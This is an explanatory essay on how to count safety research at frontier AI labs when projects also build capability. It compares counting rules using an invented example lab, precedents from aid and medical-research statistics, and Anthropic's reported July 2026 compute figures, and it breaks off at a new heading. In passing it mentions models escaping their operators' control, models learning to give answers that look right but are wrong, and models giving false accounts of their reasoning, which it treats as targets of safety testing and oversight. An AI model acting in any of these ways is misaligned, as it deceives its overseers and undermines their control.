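# How to count safety research at AI labs when projects also build capability

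## What is being counted, and why many projects are hard to sort

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their work is capability research, which is aimed at making models do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Some is safety research, which is aimed at reducing the harm that AI systems could do through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. A newcomer to the field would naturally ask what share of a lab's research is safety research.

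There is no agreed way to count safety research at AI labs, partly because labs are secretive. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a company post proposing figures that labs could publish, starts from the premise that the public cannot see what goes on inside them. But even with the same complete records, two people could report very different shares for safety, because much of the work serves both safety and capability and they might classify it differently. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic put safety at about 6% of its research compute in a sample week in July 2026. That figure depends on how Anthropic classified work that serves both purposes.

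### Inputs and totals

A lab can count its research effort in compute, in staff time or in money.

Compute is the computing power supplied by specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on regulating the speed of AI development, treats it as a frontier lab's main input. Scheduling software automatically records how many chips each job occupied and for how long, so the total can be reliable even when a job's label is not. Staff time is closer to what most people mean by "research effort", and a lab can count it in people or in hours. Counting people is easy, but an engineer who keeps the training cluster running works for every project at once, and a member of the safety team may spend half a quarter on a product launch. Money puts chips, salaries and outside contracts on one scale, but it can be hard to decide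 how much to charge a project for chips that the lab bought two years ago.

The three can give quite different shares for the same lab. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution about its own compute figures, which is that safety research usually needs less compute than large training runs. Ten people studying the inside of a finished model may need only a small set of chips, while ten people running a large training job may use tens of thousands. A lab can therefore employ many safety researchers and still use only a small share of its compute for safety. Staff time is also becoming a poorer guide as AI agents take on more of the work, because the agents' part appears in compute logs but not in timesheets. Soni reports Anthropic's statement that, as of August 2026, its model Claude collaborated with humans on more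 than 90% of the company's research work.

Whatever the input, the result is a fraction:

safety share = effort counted as safety ÷ a stated total

The share of compute that goes to safety research depends on the total it is measured against, which is easy to leave out. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how a lab might divide its compute. In its reference case, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to running finished models for paying customers. Safety research is then 5% of all compute, but the same work is about 9% (5 parts in 55) of research and development (R&D) compute, which excludes serving customers. The size of the gap depends on how much a lab spends on serving customers, and the reference case is no guide to that. Gan also cites the 2026 accounts of one frontier lab, where at least 73% of compute spending went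 to something other than serving paying customers.

A safety program's share of a lab's compute is also different from the amount it receives. In Gan's scenario, a lab's compute doubles every six months, so a program with a constant 5% share has twice as much compute after half a year. The lab could cut the share and still expand the program.

A reader can usually correct for an unusual denominator with one more published number. The numerator is harder to correct because somebody has to decide, project by project, what counts as safety. Gan notes that cloud providers, observing from outside the lab, can see whether a job on their machines is training a model or serving customers, but that telling safety research from capability research is more difficult.

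### Four kinds of dual-purpose work

Dual-purpose projects, which serve both safety and capability by intention or in effect, are hard to sort, and they may well be the majority. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating American labs, recommends a legal minimum for safety compute, but would have auditors check mainly that labs publish the work done with it, so that nobody has to rule on whether each project is safety research. The proposal argues that a regulator would find that distinction very difficult to draw, since "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities". It attributes the difficulty both to labs knowing far more about their projects than a regulator does and to real ambiguity in the projects themselves. Better inspection would help with the gap in knowledge but do little about the ambiguity, as four common kinds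 of work show.

Training on human preferences is the most familiar of them. A model fresh from its main training run can continue a text but is an unreliable assistant. To change that, the lab has people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. It then trains a second model to predict those judgments, and uses the predictions as a score to adjust the first model so that it gives highly rated answers more often. This can teach a model to refuse help with an attack, or to admit that it does not know something, which are safety goals. It is also a large part of what turns a text predictor into a product that follows instructions. Anthropic's *Alignment*, the page of the team that works on how the company's models behave, describes methods and datasets for making Claude "helpful, harmless, and honest", and also lists work on the assistant's persona. Harmlessness is a safety aim, helpfulness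 is much of what customers pay for, and honesty belongs to both. Sorting the training data would not cleanly separate safety from capability either, because a person who marks an accurate answer as better than an invented one makes the model both safer and more useful.

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A modern model's behavior arises from billions of numbers set during training, not from code written line by line. Researchers look for patterns of internal activity that go with recognizable concepts, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the output changes as they expected. This work could improve safety by exposing problems that don't show in a model's answers, such as when it gives a false account of how it reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *Research*, an overview of the company's teams, presents interpretability as a foundation for AI safety.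 Engineers can also use the same knowledge to learn why a model keeps failing at a type of problem, or which parts they could remove to make it cheaper to run. These capability gains are less certain than those from preference training, and they may arrive years after the project ends or never.

A third kind of work concerns tasks that people find hard to check. Preference training relies on a person being able to see which of two answers is better, and this fails when the answers are long computer programs or intricate proofs. Researchers who work on this problem, often under the name "scalable oversight", try splitting the task into pieces small enough to check, having another model criticize the answer, or having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. They worry that a model rewarded for answers that look right will learn to produce answers that look right even when they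 are wrong, which is dangerous if people come to rely on it for things they cannot verify. The same methods also let a lab train models to give better answers on hard programming and research tasks, where labs most want improvement. For example, a critic that finds deliberate sabotage in a program will also find ordinary bugs. This is probably the hardest of the four kinds of work to sort, because the safety benefit and the capability benefit both come from judging the model's work more accurately.

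Dangerous-capability tests are meant to serve safety, but they can also help build capability. Testers check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its operators' control, and the lab uses the results to decide on safeguards and release. A model's failure proves little unless the testers tried hard to make it succeed, so they give it tools, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training on similar tasks. Anthropic describes the job of its Frontier Red Team, the group that stress-tests its systems, as understanding "the full extent of their current capabilities". The same techniques can improve a model's performance in a product, and capability researchers can use a demanding test as a target. This benefit is a by-product, though, and is likely to be smaller than in the other three cases.

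### Aim and effect

Some of the confusion comes from treating a project's aim and its effect as the same thing. The aim is what the people who proposed and approved the project wanted from it, and the effect is what it did. Suppose a team builds a model that criticizes code so that human reviewers can catch sabotage. Six months later, the product group uses that critic to grade programs during training, and the next model writes better code. The project's aim was safety, but its effect included a gain in capability. A capability gain that comes from safety work is called a capability spillover.

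Ordinary capability research can also improve safety. A model that makes fewer mistakes may also make fewer dangerous ones, and cheaper models make it affordable to have one AI system monitor another. If improving safety were enough for a project to count as safety research, a lab could count much of its research program.

Even short definitions differ on this point. Gan describes safety research by its effect, as research that makes models less likely to cause harm. The opening paragraph above calls it research *meant* to reduce harm, which is about aim, so a well-designed safety project that fails counts under that definition but not under Gan's.

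A project's aims are available on the day it starts, and a lab can find them in planning documents. But they are easy to exaggerate, and a team that expects its employer to publish a safety share has a reason to mention safety in its proposals. Effects are harder to misrepresent, but they emerge slowly and depend on what other teams do with the results. Measuring them also requires estimating how capable the lab's models would have become without the project. The spillover figures in use are therefore assumptions. To estimate the effect of its proposed minimums, the AI Futures Project assumes that a lab spends 25% of its compute on safety research, and that the unintended capability spillover is worth as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability. The proposal uses the 5% figure as a modeling input and doesn't base it on measurement.

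The size of the spillover from safety work to capability matters for regulation as well as for counting. Gan models how much a regulator loses by fixing a lab's compute shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. The loss is small if safety work does not advance capability. If it does, the same shares have different drawbacks, and learning the size of the spillover changes which divisions of compute are acceptable to the regulator.

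### An example lab

An invented lab lets us compare counting rules without arguing about the facts. It divides 1,000 units of research effort among five projects, and this total excludes the resources it uses to serve customers. The units could be compute, staff time or money, though a real lab would need a separate table for each.

| Project | Work | Units | Aims | Part of the effort that is for safety |
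|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| A | Large-scale training | 600 | Capability only | 0% |
| B | Preference training | 200 | Capability first, safety an important second aim | 20% |
| C | Supervision methods for hard-to-check tasks | 100 | Safety and capability equally | 50% |
| D | Interpretability | 60 | Safety first, capability second | 80% |
| E | Dangerous-capability tests | 40 | Safety only | 100% |

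The percentages in the last column are made up for this example. A real lab would have to estimate them, and honest estimates could differ. For project B, one manager might use the fraction of comparisons that concern refusals and honesty, while another might ask the staff how they divided their hours. The two methods might not both give 20%, and neither has an obvious way to count the many comparisons that teach the model to be both safer and more useful.

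The rest of the discussion refers to four rules for turning such a table into a safety share. Under the primary-purpose rule, the lab counts each project wholly under its main aim. Under the significant-objective rule, it counts a project fully as safety if safety is an important stated aim, even if not the main one. Under proportional allocation, it divides each project's cost between the aims by percentage. Under the strict exclusion rule, it counts only work with little or no capability benefit as safety.

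The rules require different information. A lab using either of the first two needs only the column of aims, while proportional allocation depends entirely on the percentages. The strict exclusion rule depends on effects, which the table leaves out, so the lab would first have to judge each project's capability spillover. Project C has no main aim, so a lab using the primary-purpose rule also needs a tie-break to classify it.

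## Counting each project by its primary purpose

Under the primary-purpose rule, the example lab counts interpretability (project D, 60 units) and dangerous-capability tests (E, 40 units) as safety, and large-scale training (A, 600 units) and preference training (B, 200 units) as capability. Work on supervision methods (C, 100 units) is a tie. The lab's safety share is 10% (100 of 1,000 units) if it counts ties as capability, and 20% if it counts them as safety. Because the same work can produce either figure, a published share means little unless the lab also states how it counts ties. The lab could avoid the choice by reporting 10% safety, 80% capability and 10% tied.

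One argument for the rule is that the lab counts every unit of effort once, so the categories add up to 100% and the safety share can rise only if another share falls. If the lab counted project C under both safety and capability, the two shares would add up to 110%, and both could grow in the same year.

The rule also makes it hard to inflate the safety figure with minor safety aims. If a manager adds a paragraph about safety to the proposal for project A, the project's 600 units still count as capability. To move them, the manager would have to argue that safety is the main reason for the lab's largest training run, which few colleagues would believe.

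Another advantage is that the lab only has to rank each project's aims. If two managers disagree about whether safety accounts for 20% or 35% of preference training, the result is the same, because capability is the main aim either way. Errors matter only when they move a project across the halfway point, but then the effect is large. If ties count as capability, rating project C at 51% safety instead of 50% doubles the lab's safety share from 10% to 20%.

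### Precedents in official statistics

Government statisticians faced the same problem long before AI labs did. Under the OECD's Frascati Manual, the international guide to measuring research and development, governments sort their research budgets by socio-economic objective, such as defense, health, energy or agriculture. Many programs have more than one objective, and governments report each program's research budget under its primary one. If a government pays for a new aircraft mainly to equip its air force, but also to help its manufacturers win export orders, it reports the research budget under defense, and the export aim does not appear.

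Purpose also takes priority over content. Suppose a defense ministry funds research into how certain chemicals affect the human body, to protect soldiers from them. The content is medical, but the budget belongs under defense. Interpretability research at an AI lab should likewise be classified by its purpose rather than its subject. If a product team studies a model's internal workings to find parts it can remove to cut running costs, the study is capability research.

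The manual contains two principles for projects that grow out of other projects. Under "direct derivation", work that exists only because another program needs it belongs with that program. If a lab builds a secure facility solely for its dangerous-capability tests, the facility counts as safety. Under "indirect spin-off", work that adapts one project's results for a different purpose counts toward the new purpose, and the original project keeps its classification. The team that built the code critic described earlier to catch sabotage therefore did safety research, while the product group that later adapted it to grade programs during training did capability research. A capability spillover never changes how the lab classifies the original project, which critics of the rule may well consider a defect.

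Counting by primary purpose suits public research budgets better than it suits AI labs, because budget documents usually state what the money is for before anyone spends it, and the ministry that pays is often separate from the institute that does the research. At a lab, the same company decides what each project is for and reports the safety share.

Environmental protection expenditure accounts, which European countries compile every year, use a similar main-purpose test. Spending counts if its main purpose is to prevent, reduce or eliminate pollution or other damage to the environment. A factory's chimney filter qualifies. A measure that happens to benefit the environment does not qualify if the firm takes it mainly for technical reasons or to protect its own workers. The test works well for equipment like the filter that has no other purpose. It works less well for a production line that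 is both cleaner and more efficient than the one it replaced, so in such cases statisticians try to count only the extra cost of the cleaner design, rather than all of the spending or none of it. Counting AI projects by main purpose likewise works well for dangerous-capability tests but less well for preference training, which can make a model both safer and more capable.

### Anthropic's compute figures for July 2026

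On 17 September 2026 Anthropic, a frontier lab, published a snapshot of its own operations that seems to follow the primary-purpose rule, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Infobae reports that the compute figures cover the week of 13 to 20 July. In that week about 6% of the compute for AI R&D went to safety work, including alignment, interpretability and evaluations. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Soni reports that Anthropic counted compute as capability when the work advanced safety and capability equally, and called its figures conservative for this reason.

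Anthropic measured compute because it considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. That is a good reason to trust the total, but a weaker reason to trust the 6%, which also depends on how somebody labeled the work.

The tie-break is the best evidence of which rule Anthropic used. A lab needs one only if it assigns each piece of work to whichever side is larger. Under proportional allocation it would split evenly balanced work in half, and under the strict exclusion rule it would already have left out any work with a substantial capability benefit. But the evidence is indirect. Soni writes of compute that "advanced" safety and capability, which is closer to effect than to aim, while Infobae lists research topics. Anthropic may have sorted its work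 by purpose, by expected effect or by field, and the three methods would give different results for some of it. For example, the product team's cost-cutting interpretability study would count as safety if the lab sorted by field.

Press accounts of the disclosure do not explain who did the sorting, or whether they sorted whole projects or individual computing jobs. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged two difficulties with its measurements in general: labs have no standard methods, and using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk. The second difficulty would affect the compute figures if Claude helped to sort the jobs. If jobs were sorted individually, some of the sorting was probably automated, because about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, and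 no manager could state the aim of every job the agents started.

One solution is to assign each job the purpose of the project it came from, much as statisticians do under direct derivation. This requires records linking jobs to projects. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for verifying how labs divide their compute, would have labs keep such records. The log for each R&D job would identify its owner, the agent that started it, and any agents or jobs it started. A reviewer could then trace a chain of jobs back to a project that a person had approved.

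Anthropic calls its figures conservative, which is fair with respect to ties. If tied work used another 4% of R&D compute, counting it as safety would have raised the safety share to 10%. The press accounts do not give the amount of tied work, so readers cannot calculate what Anthropic's share would actually have been.

Even with a conservative tie-break, the share of effort that went to safety could be below 6%, because the primary-purpose rule counts all the work in a safety-first project as safety, including the part that builds capability. For example, a lab could have 940 units of pure capability training and 60 units of interpretability work like project D, in which 80% of the effort is for safety. The lab has no ties, and its safety share under the rule is 6%, but only 48 units, or 4.8% of the total, are for safety. Anthropic's 6% could be too low or too high as a measure of safety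 effort, depending on how much safety work its capability projects include and how much capability work its safety projects include.

The choice of week could also matter, because the safety share can change when a large training run starts or stops, even if the safety teams change nothing. If a lab uses 60 units of chips for safety every week, its safety share is 6% in a week when R&D uses 1,000 units in total. If a large run then ends and 300 of those units move to serving customers, the share rises to 8.6%. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish its measures regularly, and figures for a series of weeks would show how large these swings are.

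### How news reports garbled the figures

*Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary's article for Bloomberg, reports that between 6% and 12% of Anthropic's computing resources, depending on the type of research, went to "safety monitoring". In the other accounts, the 6% is a share of R&D compute, not of all compute. If R&D were half of Anthropic's compute, safety research would be 3% of the total. The 6% also covers all AI R&D, while the 12% covers only the part that AI carried out, so the two numbers are not the ends of a range.

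Safety monitoring is also different from safety research. Monitoring means running systems that check for misuse or misbehavior while a model is at work. Anthropic's post covers monitoring separately, as a measurement of how well the company oversees its agents. In a hypothetical disclosure by Dean and Larsen, classifiers that check for misuse take 4% of a lab's compute, and R&D with minimal capability benefits takes another 4%. Counting both as safety research would double the reported figure.

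EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports the 6% correctly but says that AI-driven research accounted for about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute. Soni, Infobae and Business Today all describe the 12% as the share of AI-driven research compute that went to safety. Because these three agree, EconoTimes very likely misread the 12% figure.

The mistake could have practical consequences. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents as one way to control the pace of development. A regulator who relied on the EconoTimes figure would set such a limit in the belief that agents were using 12% of R&D compute. Their real share may be much larger, though the two published figures do put a ceiling on it. Let *x* be the percentage of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. Safety work within it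 is 12% of *x*, and cannot be more than the 6% that went to all safety work:

0.12*x* ≤ 6, so *x* ≤ 50

AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of R&D compute, assuming that Anthropic applied the same definitions to both figures. If it used a quarter, it accounted for half of all safety compute, and safety took only 4% of the remaining R&D compute. Such a gap could arise if the largest training runs, which are mostly capability work, fell outside the AI-driven part. The press accounts do not include the breakdown needed to confirm this.

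### Safety work inside larger projects

Critics of the primary-purpose rule often complain that it leaves out safety work done within larger projects. The example lab devotes 20% of its preference training to safety, and the rule counts none of those 40 units, though they equal all of the lab's dangerous-capability testing. The rule also counts some capability work as safety work, but this error is smaller, since the interpretability project adds only 12 units of capability work to the safety total. Real labs probably have a similar imbalance, because their biggest projects are training runs aimed mainly at capability, and a small part of a big run can exceed the budget of an entire safety team. If 5% of project A were for safety, that would be 30 units, half the size of the interpretability project.

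Counting by primary purpose could also reward labs for keeping safety work separate from their main training process. A lab that makes safety part of that process reports a lower share of safety research than one that does the same work as a separate project, even if the work is more effective as part of the main process.

Defenders can reply that the figure is useful because it leaves this work out. The example lab would train its models on human preferences even if it did not care about safety, because customers want an assistant that follows instructions. It would be much less likely to pay for dangerous-capability tests. On this view, the primary-purpose share measures the work that depends most on a lab's commitment to safety and that a lab under commercial pressure would be most tempted to cut. This is a persuasive reason to publish the figure, but the figure still does not measure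 all safety effort.

The example lab could address part of the complaint by reporting a second figure. It would keep its headline share at 10% and state separately that another 30% of its effort went to projects B and C, which it counts as capability but which also have an important safety aim. The lab would not have to estimate how much of preference training is for safety, and the categories would still add up to 100%.

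The omission can matter even if a lab applies the rule in the same way each year, because consistency helps only if the work keeps roughly the same structure. Suppose the example lab finds a way to do half of its interpretability work during preference training, and moves 30 units from project D to project B. Its safety share falls from 10% to 7%, although nobody has stopped doing safety research.

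### Deciding what the main aim is

The other serious objection is that a project's main aim may be whatever its manager says it is. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, say that a definition governments or labs use to limit capability work must remain effective even when companies "adjust or reframe their activities" to escape it, and that reasonable experts should largely agree on how to apply it. They observe that the simplest way to meet these requirements is to classify everything a lab does as capability. That definition would be no use for calculating a safety share, because the share would always be zero.

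A rule based on a project's aims is vulnerable to reframing. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capability compute among the loopholes that worry them most, and point out that it can happen without explicit deception once a figure becomes a target. A manager who sincerely thinks a project could count as either safety or capability work will tend to choose the answer the company would like to publish.

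A project's stated aim is only part of the evidence about its purpose. Minutes and budget requests may record why executives approved it, and a team's targets show what it had to deliver to keep its funding. A reviewer can also ask whether the lab would still fund the project if one of its aims disappeared. The example lab would continue most of its preference training for the product alone, so capability is the main aim. It would continue interpretability for safety, even with no prospect of better or cheaper models. It might fund the supervision methods in project C for either reason alone, so the two aims are tied. Two reviewers could still disagree, but their disagreement would be about records and budgets, which the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit could also examine.

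Counting ties as capability gives some further protection. It also fits the approach of Westover and Sheffield, who would rather have a lab classify harmless work as capability than have capability work escape the definition. As the 51% case shows, though, a tie-break alone is easy to get around. Two aims are almost never exactly equal, so in practice a tie is a case that is too close to call, and the lab decides which cases qualify. If the example lab treated everything from 40% to 60% safety as a tie, a manager would have to claim more than 60% to move project C into safety, and would need much better evidence. Press accounts do not report how wide a range Anthropic treated as equal, so its tie-break could have been strict or lenient.

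Westover and Sheffield also keep their task manageable by ignoring activities that use little compute. That makes sense for a limit on capability work, where the largest projects make up most of the total. It would not work for measuring the safety share, because all of the safety projects may be small. In the example lab, the whole 10% comes from projects D and E, the two smallest.

The preference for overcounting capability has a similar limitation. If the purpose is to restrain capability research, wrongly exempting a project does more damage than wrongly restricting one. Someone who wants to know how much a lab does for safety has no such reason to prefer either error, and would learn more if the tied work were listed separately.

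## Counting every project with a significant safety aim

Under the significant-objective rule, the example lab counts in full every project with an important safety aim: preference training (project B, 200 units), supervision methods (C, 100), interpretability (D, 60) and dangerous-capability tests (E, 40). It leaves out only large-scale training (A, 600). The safety share is 40%, compared with 10% under the primary-purpose rule with ties counted as capability. The lab needs no tie-break for project C, because safety is an important aim even if it isn't the main one.

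### Safety built into ordinary development

The argument for the rule is that much safety work happens inside projects a lab would run anyway. For example, one team may handle both refusals and helpfulness in preference training. The model that learns to refuse is then the one customers use, and the team notices early if a change meant to make the model more helpful also makes it less careful. The primary-purpose rule and a count of people on safety teams would both leave out this work.

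Under the significant-objective rule, a lab's safety share no longer falls when the lab makes safety part of everyone's job instead of leaving it to a separate group. If the example lab moves half of its interpretability work into preference training, its share stays at 40%, because both projects count in full.

However, counting every project with a significant safety aim can penalize a lab for moving safety work into a dedicated team. Suppose the lab takes the 40 units of safety work out of preference training and gives them to a new safety team, which does the same work. The remaining 160 units of preference training no longer have a safety aim, so the lab stops counting them, and its share falls from 40% to 24%. Under the primary-purpose rule, the same reorganization would raise the share from 10% to 14%. The case for integrated safety work is a good reason to count those 40 units wherever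 they sit in the lab, but a much weaker reason to count the other 160.

### How the Rio markers work

Development aid has a similar problem. A government may design an irrigation scheme mainly to grow more food but partly to help farmers cope with a drier climate. A count of dedicated climate projects would miss it. Since the late 1990s, donor governments have therefore scored their projects with "Rio markers", named after the environmental treaties from the 1992 summit in Rio de Janeiro. The four current markers cover biodiversity, desertification, climate change mitigation (limiting emissions) and climate change adaptation (coping with the effects).

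The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026) gives officials the current instructions for scoring projects. For each marker, an official starts with the documents on which the donor based its funding decision. If they do not state the aim, the score is 0, or "not targeted", however much the project helps. If they do state it, and the project includes activities that serve it, the score depends on whether the donor would have funded the project without that aim. If not, the score is 2, or "principal". If the donor would have funded the project anyway but changed its design to serve the aim, the score is 1, or "significant". A blank means that nobody has assessed the project.

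In one of the handbook's examples, a project to help clinics deal with waterborne disease can carry the adaptation marker if its aim is to prepare them for the extra disease that climate change will bring, but not if it makes no mention of climate change.

The line between "significant" and "not targeted" can be hard to draw. According to the OECD, a project is more likely to be "not targeted" if it only limits the environmental damage it would itself cause, complies with local environmental law, or uses technology that any sensible builder would choose. A token effort, such as greening a school's roof during a larger renovation, is also not enough to count as "significant". An AI lab could adopt most of these exclusions but would have to change the one about a project's own damage. Much of a lab's safety work is meant to reduce the harm that its own models could do, so a literal reading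 would exclude the safety part of preference training.

Officials score each marker separately, so one wetland project might be "principal" for biodiversity and "significant" for adaptation. A project can have two principal aims if the donor would not have funded it without both.

The OECD warns against treating the resulting totals as exact amounts. Its handbook describes the markers as "descriptive rather than strictly quantitative" because each applies to a project's full value. A $10 million project with both climate markers adds $10 million to the mitigation total and $10 million to the adaptation total. To find total climate aid, an analyst must add the two totals and subtract the overlap. Even then, the result is the full value of projects with a climate aim, which can be much more than the money spent on that aim.

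The markers are not well suited to defining how much climate finance a country has provided. Carbon Brief's *COP29* explains that they were never meant for this, but governments used them because there was no official guidance. Most wealthy countries now base their reports to the UN on the markers, usually counting only a fixed percentage of the funding for "significant" projects.

### Medical research grants in several categories

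The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, also counts one project in several categories. Every year it reports its spending by disease, condition and research area, with 332 categories as of June 2026. Software compares each project's description with a list of terms that experts have chosen and weighted for each category. If the match is close enough, the project's entire budget counts toward that category. The category totals therefore do not add up to the NIH budget, according to NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026).

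Some NIH institutes used to divide a project's budget between categories. NIH's *Reasons Funding Levels Might Change*, a 2009 page, explains the switch to the present system with an invented genetics study that has two aims involving stem cells and one involving biotechnology. Under the old method, an institute might have counted the study as 100% genetics, 66% stem cell research and 33% biotechnology. Under the new one, it counts as 100% genetics and 100% stem cell research, and its weaker link to biotechnology does not count. NIH gave up the percentages because the number of aims involving stem cells does not show how much of the money went to them, and it had no accounts detailed enough to show this. AI labs may well lack such accounts for preference training too.

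An advantage of NIH's method over the Rio markers is that software applies the same definition to every project. Until recently, staff coded the women's health category by hand and included clinical trials with female participants and studies of conditions that affect women differently, even if the research did not focus on women's health. NIH (2025) acknowledged that this had led to "overcounting of some projects". It moved the category to software and stopped publishing the old figures because they were not comparable with the new ones.

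A year later NIH changed its method again, to reduce double counting across funding sources. NIH (2026) warned that some of the apparent cuts came from the new method, and recalculated the two previous years for every category that changed by 2% or more. A lab that revises its definition of a safety aim should do the same, or readers will mistake the effect of the new definition for a change in its research.

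### What outsiders found when they rescored climate aid

Donors score their own projects, and several groups of researchers have checked the scores. Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, a working paper that became a 2011 article in *World Development*, examined 636,962 aid projects by 21 donors from 1995 to 2008. The donors had marked 10,414 of them as climate-related, including a Belgian film festival and a tobacco-control project from New Zealand. The researchers searched the project descriptions for keywords, read the matches, and then reviewed the marked projects that their search had missed. They confirmed 4,321 of the marked projects (41%) and rejected 3,226 (31%). The other 2,867 (28%) had descriptions with too little detail to judge.

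Donors also failed to mark some relevant projects. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 12,238 projects that had some link to climate but no marker, although many concerned adaptation, which the only climate marker at the time did not officially cover.

They also tested whether politics influenced the scoring. For each extra percentage point of seats that green parties held in a country's parliament, the share of its aid projects marked as climate-related was about 0.1 percentage points higher, after allowing for what the projects did. That is not negligible, since donors had marked only 1.6% of all projects. Haste and confusion about the definition also seem to have affected the scoring.

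For *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised* (2017), Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues read the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked for adaptation in 2012. They found no explicit adaptation aim in 3,444 (66%) and too little information in another 439 (8%). Donors had scored 3,807 projects as "significant", while the researchers gave that score to only 443. Over 70% of the "significant" projects had no clear link to adaptation or too little information, while more than a third of the "principal" projects had a questionable link. Donors had claimed $10.1 billion of adaptation-related aid, of which the researchers judged about $2.35 billion to be genuine.

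These rates probably overstate the problem. Weikmans and colleagues scored each project only once and relied on short public descriptions, while some of the officials who chose the original scores had fuller records. To estimate the effect, Borst, Wencker and Niekler (2022), in *Using Text Classification with a Bayesian Correction for Estimating Overreporting*, trained a language model to imitate the 2017 scoring. They then ran it on a sample of 117 projects that experts for the charity CARE had assessed using detailed project information. Donors had scored 54% of the projects too high according to the model, which used only the descriptions, but 22% according to the experts.

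The gap was just as wide on a larger scale. For 46,280 projects from five big donors between 2010 and 2019, the model alone put the share scored too high at 75%. After correcting for the difference between the model and the experts, Borst and colleagues estimated 32% (95% range 20% to 48%). The correction depends on one small sample, but it uses the best information about what the projects were for. It suggests that donors scored roughly a third of their marked projects too high, which is serious but much less than two-thirds.

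Short descriptions also make it hard to compare donors. *Consistent and Replicable Estimation of Bilateral Climate Finance* (Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli, 2022) ran another classifier on 2.7 million aid projects and concluded that actual climate finance may be much lower than totals based on the markers. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, a review of the field, reports that this classifier found a climate link in about 90% of Canada's "principal" projects but only 19% of Japan's. Japan may have marked its projects less carefully, but its descriptions are also unusually short, with a median of 78 characters against 315 for the other four donors that Borst and colleagues studied.

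The scoring has also drifted over time. The share of aid from individual governments that carries a climate marker has risen from 7% to 27% since 2009, according to Development Initiatives, and most of the increase came from "significant" projects. Spending on "principal" projects grew only about as fast as aid in general. Part of the increase came from better record-keeping, because donors used to leave much more of their aid unscored. But Development Initiatives trained a model on the British foreign ministry's 2022 labels and used it to relabel earlier years. By this constant standard, the ministry's climate aid had grown by 7% since 2016, while the official figures showed 34%.

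### How far the lesson carries over to AI labs

Like aid donors, AI labs classify their own projects, benefit from a high figure, and have staff who may disagree about what the definition covers. So the aid studies are good evidence that a lab using this rule would overcount somewhat, mainly in projects where safety is the lesser aim. They also suggest that a lab could overcount without intending to mislead.

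The studies do not show how large the error would be at a lab. An AI researcher probably understands safety better than a busy aid official understands climate policy, which would reduce mistakes. But making AI safer is a much less clear aim than limiting greenhouse gas emissions, and a lab's staff could apply an unclear definition generously in good faith. Outsiders cannot repeat the studies at a lab because labs do not publish the kind of project lists and descriptions that the studies used.

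If labs did publish descriptions, a check based on text alone would be easy to pass, because a lab can use its own models to write a plausible safety rationale for any project within seconds. In the aid database, the median description grew from 231 to 345 characters between 2010 and 2019, and Borst and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake longer descriptions for better scoring.

### Double counting, and a share that can reach 100%

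Within the 40%, the example lab counts each unit only once. Double counting appears when it applies the same rule to capability. Capability is an important aim of projects A, B, C and D, which total 960 units, so the two shares are 40% and 96%, or 136% together. The OECD's remedy works here too. Projects B, C and D, with 360 units, appear in both shares, and subtracting their 36% brings the total back to 100%. The lab could also report three groups that do not overlap:

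- 4% of its effort is in projects with only a safety aim.
- 36% is in projects with both aims.
- 60% is in projects with only a capability aim.

More troubling, the rule lets a lab raise its safety share to 100% with hardly any extra safety work. Suppose the example lab spends 10 of the 600 units in large-scale training on a filter that removes weapons instructions from the training text. If it then declares safety an important aim of the whole project, its safety share rises from 40% to 100%.

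Both precedents offer some protection against overcounting. Under the OECD's guidance, an official would probably judge the filter too small a part of the project to earn a "significant" score. NIH scores the components of its large grants separately, and a lab that did this would count the filter as a separate project, giving a safety share of 41%. But the lab would have to divide its projects in the same way every year, because merging a small safety project into a large training run could raise the share.

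The rule also gives managers a reason to add a safety aim to a project's documents without changing the work. The best defense is to ask what the lab would have done differently without that aim. In preference training, for example, the lab would have left out many of the comparisons about refusals and honesty. If nobody can name a difference, the aim is not significant. This test would catch some empty claims, but only if somebody applies it. The aid donors already had a written rule requiring documents to state the aim explicitly, yet the recounts found many projects whose public descriptions did not mention it.

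### Publishing the figure beside the main-aim share

Some of these objections are weaker if the lab describes the figure accurately. The example lab would mislead readers if it said "40% of our research is safety research", because most of its preference training serves capability. It could accurately say that 40% of its research is in projects with a significant safety aim, including 10% in projects whose main aim is safety.

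Publishing the two figures together also makes drift easier to notice. Development Initiatives could trace the growth in climate aid to "significant" projects only because donors had scored them separately from "principal" ones. If a lab's wider figure rose from 40% to 60% while the narrower one stayed at 10%, readers would know to ask which projects had acquired a safety aim.

Publishing both figures would still not reveal some changes in the amount of safety work. If the example lab halved the safety work within preference training, from 40 units to 20, neither figure would change as long as safety remained an important aim of the project. Some news reports would probably quote only the larger figure and call it the share of research that goes to safety.

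## Splitting each project between its aims

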